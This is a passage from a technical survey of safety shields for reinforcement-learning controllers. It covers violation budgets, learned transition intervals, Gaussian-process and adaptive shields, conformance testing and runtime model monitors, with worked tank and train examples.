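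A saturated shield enforces the limit, and allowing any more behaviour would break that limit. Heck and colleagues prove that one always exists. They approximate it by adding choices from an agent's logs one at a time, keeping each only if the worst agent the shield allows still meets the limit. The table compares the result with an ordinary shield and a common heuristic that blocks an action if its risk exceeds the lowest available risk by too much. Percentages are the share of the agent's actions that each shield allowed, with the resulting risk in brackets.

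| Task and agent | Risk limit | Ordinary shield | Heuristic | Built from logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, greedy | 10% | 2% (0%) | 2% (0%) | 20% (10%) |
| Power management, greedy | 5% | 77% (0%) | 100% (48%) | 85% (5%) |
| Small drone task, cautious | 5% | 55% (0%) | 73% (0.2%) | 86% (1.1%) |
| Small drone task, random | 5% | 72% (0%) | 84% (5.2%) | 72% (0%) |

The heuristic can miss the limit by a wide margin. The shield built from logs never does, but it gave no benefit for the random drone agent, whose choices rarely repeat. This shield also depends on the order of the logs, because an early choice can use up allowed risk that a more useful one would need.

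Heck and colleagues can also build the shield while the agent runs, but they update it only between episodes because updating it after every step would be unsafe. In the five-state example, the shield would then allow the bad action in whichever state the agent had just reached, so the agent could take that action in both states.

### Violation budgets

The agent can avoid this dilemma by deciding in advance where to spend its risk. Edwin Hamel-De le Court, Thom Badings and colleagues do this in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Each run starts with a violation budget equal to the permitted risk p. At each decision, the agent proposes an action and a new budget v(C′) for every possible next cell. If y is the current budget, the shield accepts the proposal when

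v(C′) ≥ β(C′) for every C′, and maxₚ Σ p(C′) v(C′) ≤ y

In the five-state example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.5. It can assign 1 to the first state and 0 to the second, or the reverse, since the average is 0.5 either way, but it can't assign 1 to both. This doesn't contradict the impossibility proof, because the shields of Heck and colleagues use only past events and the proposed choice, without any such assignment.

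Suppose the current budget is 1 per cent and an action leads to a bad cell with a probability of at most 10 per cent and otherwise to a good cell. If β is 5 per cent in the bad cell and 0.1 per cent in the good one, the worst average is 0.59 per cent, so the shield accepts the action with 0.41 per cent to spare. Adding this to both cells gives new budgets of 5.41 and 0.51 per cent, whose worst average is exactly 1 per cent. The implementation adds the same amount to every cell in this way, which is simpler but stricter than the full theory. The theory also lets the agent randomise between actions, and the limit then applies to the average over them.

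The soundness theorem requires a finite abstraction, a β that passes the check above, and a starting value of β no higher than p. Under these conditions, the shield always permits at least one choice, and every agent that follows it keeps the probability of reaching an unsafe cell at or below p, whatever nature does. This bound holds because the average budget never grows and an unsafe cell needs a budget of 1.

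The optimality theorem says that for every safe strategy, some strategy that the shield permits earns almost as much reward. If the total reward always lies between −B and B, the loss is at most 2Bε, where

ε = e / (e + p − β(start))

and e is the largest gap between β and the lowest possible bound. If β is exact, nothing is lost. This theorem needs β(start) to be strictly below p. It also needs "conditional determinism", which means that each possible history of abstract states and actions must come from only one concrete history.

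### Whether a grid meets the conditions

Both theorems require that all concrete states mapped to the same abstract state have the same labels, the same available actions and, for each action, the same set of distributions over abstract states. An ordinary grid fails the last requirement. Tank levels 4 and 4.9 share a cell, but the probability that draining takes the level below 2 is 0.0004 from 4 and about 10⁻¹⁰ from 4.9.

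The modeller can restore soundness by enlarging the model so that, from every state in a cell, nature may choose any distribution allowed by the cell's intervals. All states in the cell then have the same set of distributions, and the true dynamics are one of nature's options, so the soundness theorem applies. The cells must still have correct safety labels.

Optimality is harder to recover because many tank levels produce the same history of cells. One of the paper's own test environments has the same problem. It models a media player with a data buffer, and its abstraction records a danger level and the time but leaves out the buffer. The buffer changes at random, so the abstract history doesn't determine its contents. The shield is still sound there, but the optimality theorem doesn't apply.

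### Learning the intervals from samples

If the probabilities are unknown, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues sample each abstract state and action many times and count the outcomes. They use the Clopper–Pearson formula, a standard method for estimating a probability from counts, to turn each count into an interval. They divide the permitted chance of error among all transitions so that, with 95 per cent confidence, every interval contains the true probability. The safety guarantee then holds with the same confidence.

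Sampling can again miss rare outcomes. In the media example, with 2,222 abstract states and two actions, an outcome absent from 20,000 samples can still have a probability of up to about 0.1 per cent. There are so many such outcomes that the modeller must also know either which transitions exist or the smallest probability that any existing transition can have. In the second case, once the lower bounds on the observed outcomes' probabilities add up to more than 1 minus that minimum, no other outcome is possible.

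The experiments cover six small environments, including a Pacman game with 4,624 abstract states. Shields built from intervals met the required safety probability, and their rewards rose as more samples narrowed the intervals. Shields that treated the observed frequencies as exact often failed to meet it at small and moderate sample sizes. The interval method needs a lot of data. At 20,000 samples per state and action, the media example needs about 89 million samples, and with too few samples the slippery version of Pacman had no shield. Each test used 15 episodes for each of three random seeds. Even if all 45 episodes were safe, they would support a safety probability of only about 94 per cent, so the evidence for the strictest limit, 99 per cent, comes mainly from the proof.

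When counting is used on a grid, a narrow interval around a cell's average can understate the risk from some levels in the cell, a weakness that Coppola and colleagues found in random samples from a cell. When the tank drains from random levels in [4, 5), its level falls below 2 in about 0.003 per cent of trials, but the probability from level 4 is about 13 times as high.

*Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) uses known Lipschitz bounds to make its learned intervals valid throughout each cell. It also assumes that the next state's variables are independent given the current state and action, so it can bound each one separately. With three variables and 100 intervals per variable, this takes 300 bounds per cell and action instead of a million. If the dynamics are known but the noise distribution is not, the modeller can sample only the noise, as *Sampling-Based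 Robust Control of Autonomous Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise* (2021) does with the scenario approach. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns its approximate MDP while the agent explores.

### Linear MDPs

Estimating every transition separately ignores similarities between states. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto and colleagues assume that

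Pr(x′ ∈ A | x, a) = φ₁(x, a) ν₁(A) + … + φ_d(x, a) ν_d(A)

The modeller knows the features φᵢ, but not the νᵢ, which describe how each feature affects the next state. Under the linearity assumption, the expected value of any function of the next state is a weighted sum of the features, even if the physical motion is not linear. A program can estimate the weights by least squares. It then works backwards from step N, as in the Bellman recursion, using a lower confidence bound on the probability of staying in a given set.

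The theorem guarantees, with a chosen confidence, that from every state the method accepts, some strategy keeps the system in the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. The set must be fixed before the program reads the data. If the program uses the data to search for a set, certifying that set requires fresh, independent data.

This theorem gives a shield only a limited guarantee. When N is greater than 1, an action counts as safe if the best continuation after it keeps the risk within the allowed limit. Two such actions in a row may each use up all the allowed risk, so the agent can't choose freely among them and keep the N-step guarantee. When N is 1, the agent can choose freely, but the limit applies to each step separately, so the risk builds up over a long run.

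Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method on a car that must build up momentum to climb a hill. For each of two learning algorithms, the shield raised the number of runs without a violation from 9 to 30 out of 30. The number of runs that reached the goal rose from 23 to 28 with one algorithm and fell from 23 to 20 with the other.

The theorem's guarantee doesn't cover these shields, because the experiment used a hand-tuned confidence term. The theorem also subtracts d × L × δ from each probability to account for the grid, where d is the number of features, L their Lipschitz constant and δ the grid's precision. With the experiment's 108 features, scaled as the theorem requires, this term is about 10. No probability exceeds 1, so the theorem would not certify any state on that grid.

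### Gaussian-process shields

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts a function's value together with an uncertainty, which grows with distance from the data. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses one to learn unknown dynamics without dividing the state space into cells. The method needs a backup controller and a safe region that this controller provably never leaves. For each action the agent proposes, the shield predicts the states that would follow if the backup controller then took over. It allows the action only if the predicted states, with their uncertainty, stay safe and end inside the region.

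If each check fails with a probability of at most εₜ, the total risk is at most the sum of the εₜ. This proof assumes that the model's error bounds are correct and that the predicted distributions are close to Gaussian. Checking very small risks takes no extra computation, whereas checking a risk of 1 in 10,000 by simulation would take about 46,000 runs per decision at 99 per cent confidence.

However, the shield sets the size of its uncertainty regions with a formula for one variable. For a cart-pole, which has four variables, a region designed to miss the true state 0.01 per cent of the time would miss it about 0.8 per cent of the time. The stated bound does not account for this higher rate, although a state outside the region is not necessarily unsafe.

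In ten test tasks, the trained agents had no violations under the shield, though some violations occurred early in training, before the model was accurate. How much freedom the agent has depends on the backup controller. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 observed variables, the shield overrode the agent at every step, so the backup controller chose every action. The robot stayed upright and received the full survival reward of 1,000.

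## When the real system departs from the model

Every safety theorem so far concerns the concrete system, which is itself a mathematical model. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) notes that a proof about a model covers the physical machine only to the extent that the model is adequate. For a grid-based shield, adequacy comes down to five premises:

| Premise | How to test it | What remains an assumption |
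|---|---|---|
| The machine starts in a winning cell | look up the first reading | that the reading is accurate |
| Each reading is within the modelled error of the true state | compare the sensor with a better instrument | that the sensor doesn't degrade later |
| The machine carries out each action within its tolerance and on time | log commands, responses and times | that no fault develops later |
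| The next state lies in F(x, a) | compare recorded transitions with F(x, a) | the same for states, actions and conditions that nobody recorded |
| Every state in the safe set S is harmless | study past accidents and expert knowledge | that the list of dangers is complete |

If these premises hold at every decision, the earlier induction applies to the real machine. The premise about F(x, a) is the broadest because it covers the equations, the disturbance bounds and the effects of omitted variables. A single accurately measured transition outside F(x, a) refutes it, but no number of transitions inside the set can prove it. The modeller also can't test the disturbance bound separately from the equations, because a disturbance is usually calculated as the difference between the measured and predicted next states, and that difference includes any error in the equations.

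Some faults can't be detected by comparing observed transitions with the model. Suppose the small tank's sensor always reads 1 unit too low. At a true level of 6.9 it shows 5.9, so the shield allows filling, and the tank can rise to 8.2. The readings go from 5.9 to at most 7.2, as the model predicts, so only a second sensor would reveal the fault.

Learning the dynamics from data still requires assumptions. The Gaussian-process shield of Goodall and Belardinelli, for example, needs a known bound on disturbances and known sensor noise.

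### Fitting the disturbances to recorded behaviour

In conformance testing, the modeller records the machine's behaviour and checks whether the model could have produced it. If not, the modeller enlarges the disturbance set until the model could have. *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) formulates this as an optimization problem of finding the parameters that give the smallest reachable sets containing every measurement.

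*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) keeps the modeller's equations and uses a linear program to fit only the widths of the uncertainty sets. It compares three senses in which a model can contain the measured behaviour. The weakest, reachset conformance, requires each measurement to lie in the set that the model can reach by that time from the start of the run. Trace conformance requires a single run of the model to match all the measured outputs. Simulation conformance also requires the model to match the measured states, so it must reproduce every step from one measured state to the next.

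A shield needs simulation conformance, because it computes successor sets afresh from the current state at every decision. In a simulated pendulum test, the reachable sets of models fitted for reachset conformance contained 99 per cent of new runs, but the models could not reproduce any of those runs step by step. Models fitted for simulation conformance reproduced 99 per cent of them. For a simulated quadrotor, a model fitted for simulation conformance reproduced 98 per cent of runs step by step, but its reachable sets were 1.67 times as wide in each dimension as those of a model fitted for reachset conformance.

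A larger disturbance set covers more behaviour but usually makes the shield stricter. If the small tank's disturbance can be as large as W in either direction, an agent with very fine cells has a free choice on about [3 + W, 7 − W), so each 0.1 added to W shortens this range by 0.2. With cells of width 1, the shield is the same for every W above 0 and up to 1, so a modeller who measured disturbances of up to 0.3 could assume 1 without making the shield stricter. Above 1, no shield exists, because filling is no longer guaranteed to raise the level.

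Finite data can't rule out unrecorded behaviour. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) states that conformance can be checked for the given samples but not proved in general, so Lützow and colleagues use the scenario approach described earlier to bound the probability that a new run fits the model. For a pendulum model with five widths to fit, 500 recorded runs guarantee a probability of at least 95 per cent, with less than a one-in-a-million chance that this bound is wrong. Reaching 98 per cent takes about 1,160 runs. But each run in their pendulum tests lasted only half a second. A minute of operation contains 120 such runs, so a 98 per cent guarantee still allows an average of more than two mismatches a minute.

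The bound also requires new runs to come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, which a learning agent changes as it trains.

*To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) gives an example of a fitted disturbance set that depends on the recording conditions. The disturbance is the ground effect, which changes a rotor's lift near the ground. The fitted interval runs from −0.036 to about −0.003. It excludes zero, which shows that the equations have a constant bias near the ground. Correcting the equations for this bias would leave a disturbance of about ±0.016, whereas an interval centred on zero would need ±0.036. But if the aircraft later flies higher, where the ground effect disappears, the true disturbance is close to zero and falls outside the fitted interval.

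A disturbance set fitted to measurements may not contain every disturbance the system meets in use. *Staying on Spec* (2026) computed reachable sets in advance from measured disturbances, then examined 60 physical trials in waves. In two of them, the disturbances fell outside the assumed set. With so few trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 11.5 per cent. The paper notes that such a disturbance doesn't necessarily take the system outside its reachable set, but a shield's proof would no longer cover that run.

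### Checking the model while the machine runs

Tests can't establish that the premises will keep holding, but a program can check them during operation. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a method for deriving such checks from a verified model. A theorem prover turns the question of whether the model could have moved from the previous state to the current one into arithmetic that a computer can evaluate quickly. It also proves that every transition that passes the check fits the model.

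Their example is a water tank whose controller chooses a flow and must act again within a fixed time. The check requires that:

- the flow is within its limits
- the new level equals the old level plus the flow multiplied by the elapsed time
- the controller acted in time, and the level never fell below zero.

In practice, the check also needs some tolerance for effects that the model leaves out.

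A grid-based shield can use the same idea by testing whether the measured next state lies in F(x, a). Comparing only cells is less sensitive. For example, if the small tank fills from 4.6, it should end between 5.3 and 5.9. If it ends at 6.5 instead, the disturbance was three times the assumed maximum, but comparing cells would not detect this because [6, 7) is a listed successor of [4, 5). The exact test would warn the operator while the tank is still safe.

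Sensor error makes small violations harder to detect. If each reading can be off by 0.2, the monitor must tolerate apparent disturbances of up to 0.7 to avoid false alarms, so it can miss true disturbances of up to 1.1. Comparing readings several periods apart helps, because the disturbances add up while the sensor error doesn't. The monitor is certain to detect a steady disturbance of 0.6 after three periods.

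What should happen after a mismatch is less clear. In ModelPlex, a fallback controller takes over. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018), the learning agent may take only verified actions while the observed transitions fit the model. After a mismatch it may take any action, because the proof no longer shows which ones are safe. The agent can also receive a reward for returning to states that the model describes well, which reduced the number of unsafe states in the paper's preliminary experiments.

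The safety theorem covers only runs in which every transition fits the model. After a mismatch, the shield lifts its restriction on actions, then restores it as soon as one transition fits the model again, although by then the system may have left the region that the proof covers. On a physical machine, a fallback is usually better than lifting the restriction, provided it doesn't depend on the part of the model that has just failed.

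### When detection comes one step too late

A shield can reject a bad action before the machine carries it out, but a monitor detects a disturbance outside the model's bounds only after the disturbance has affected the system. Suppose the small tank is at 5.9, where filling is allowed, and a fault causes a disturbance of 1.5. The level rises to 8.4, and the monitor correctly reports the mismatch, but only after the tank has overflowed.

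Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, prove that replacing a bad action in time preserves safety. When the physics departs from the model, their theorem requires the fallback to step in at the start of the violation, before its effects can be measured. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) describes a model in which the fallback starts too late, because the controller has already acted unsafely by the time the monitor detects the broken assumption.

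ModelPlex addresses this with a prediction monitor. Before each action, the monitor checks that the next state would still be safe under a larger deviation than the verified model allows. This again requires a bound on how far the real system can depart from the model, since no margin is enough for unlimited deviations. If the machine's rates of change can exceed the modelled disturbance bounds w by at most Δ, the modeller can recompute the growth bound with w + Δ. The resulting box contains every state the machine can reach before the monitor can react.

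The fallback must also be able to take over in any state in that box and keep the machine safe. If the small tank's fallback can only fill and drain under the same faulty conditions, the margin protects no better than an ordinary shield built for the larger disturbance, and no such shield exists for disturbances above 1.

Suppose the system has an emergency valve that closes both pipes and freezes the level, and the shield allows only filling on [3, 5) and only draining on [5, 7). Normal disturbances of up to 0.3 then keep the level within [3, 7). A single disturbance of up to 2 still leaves it within [2, 8), and the monitor can close the valve at the next decision. However, this shield never lets the agent choose its action, whereas the original shield let it choose on [4, 6).

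### Shields that tighten their bounds

Bounds wide enough to cover every plausible machine make the shield strict for all of them. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) starts with wide bounds and narrows them with measurements during operation. Its shields use formulas instead of cells. An expert writes the model with its unknown parameters, and a theorem prover establishes safety once for all valid bounds. At run time, the shield only has to insert the current numbers.

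In one example, a train must stop before position e. When its controller commands an acceleration u, the actual acceleration is θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown constants. If the strongest braking command is −B, the train can brake at a rate of at least

b = θ̲B − φ̄

where θ̲ is a lower bound on θ and φ̄ an upper bound on φ. A train at position x with speed v is safe if x + v²/(2b) ≤ e. The shield allows an action only if this will still be true at the next decision.

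Suppose B is 1 metre per second squared and the train travels at 20 metres per second. With θ̲ = 0.6 and φ̄ = 0.1, the shield must reserve 400 metres for stopping. If measurements raise θ̲ to 0.9 and lower φ̄ to 0.02, it needs only 227 metres. Feng and colleagues require that updating to tighter bounds never turns a safe state into an unsafe one.

The measurements are noisy, so each new bound has a small chance of being wrong. The shield subtracts this chance from a fixed safety budget, and the probability that the train ever becomes unsafe is at most the initial budget. Once the budget runs out, the shield keeps its current bounds and the guarantee continues to hold.

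Averaging measurements gives tighter bounds for the same risk. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the permitted risk is 10⁻⁸, one measurement requires a margin of 0.56, while an average of 25 requires 0.11. But when the unknown quantity is the slope of the track, distant measurements are less informative about the slope at the train's current position. The shield therefore adds a margin that grows with distance, and the agent learns which measurements to combine.

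The agent must choose which measurements to use before seeing their values, because otherwise it could keep only the favourable ones. It also must not reuse a measurement in a later control period, because the values it has already seen may have influenced where the train went next.

Feng and colleagues tested the method in simulation. The table shows average rewards after training, and the last column gives the average number of crashes during training without a shield.

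| Task | No shield | Fixed bounds | Adaptive bounds | Crashes without a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on irregular tracks, accurate sensor | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
| Train on smooth tracks, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
| Robot finding a bridge in the dark | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

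Neither kind of shield allowed a crash. In the train and aircraft tasks, adaptive bounds recovered between about half and nearly all of the reward lost with fixed bounds. The robot could not learn its task with fixed bounds, because it had to discover where the bridge was. Shielding added less than 15 per cent to the training time. The expert's work is harder to automate, although 27 of the 32 statements that needed proof could be proved automatically or almost automatically, and an experienced user could prove each of the others in under an hour.

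The absence of crashes supports the theorem and the software, but the simulated environments were built to satisfy the shield's assumptions. On a real train, someone would have to justify the form of the equations, the noise distribution and the claim that θ and φ are constant. If the brakes wear after the shield has learned that θ is at least 0.9, and the true value falls to 0.7, the train needs 294 metres to stop, 67 more than the shield has reserved. The modeller could allow for wear by loosening the bound on θ over time at an assumed maximum rate, much as Feng and colleagues loosen their slope bound as the train moves.

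A grid-based shield could adapt similarly by switching between shields computed in advance for different bounds. Switching to tighter bounds is safe if they are correct and the grid stays the same. Every cell then has the same successors or fewer, so a winning cell remains winning. Switching back to looser bounds can fail, because the current cell may be losing under them. The modeller would also have to solve a separate game for every set of bounds, and the amount of computation grows quickly when several parameters are unknown.
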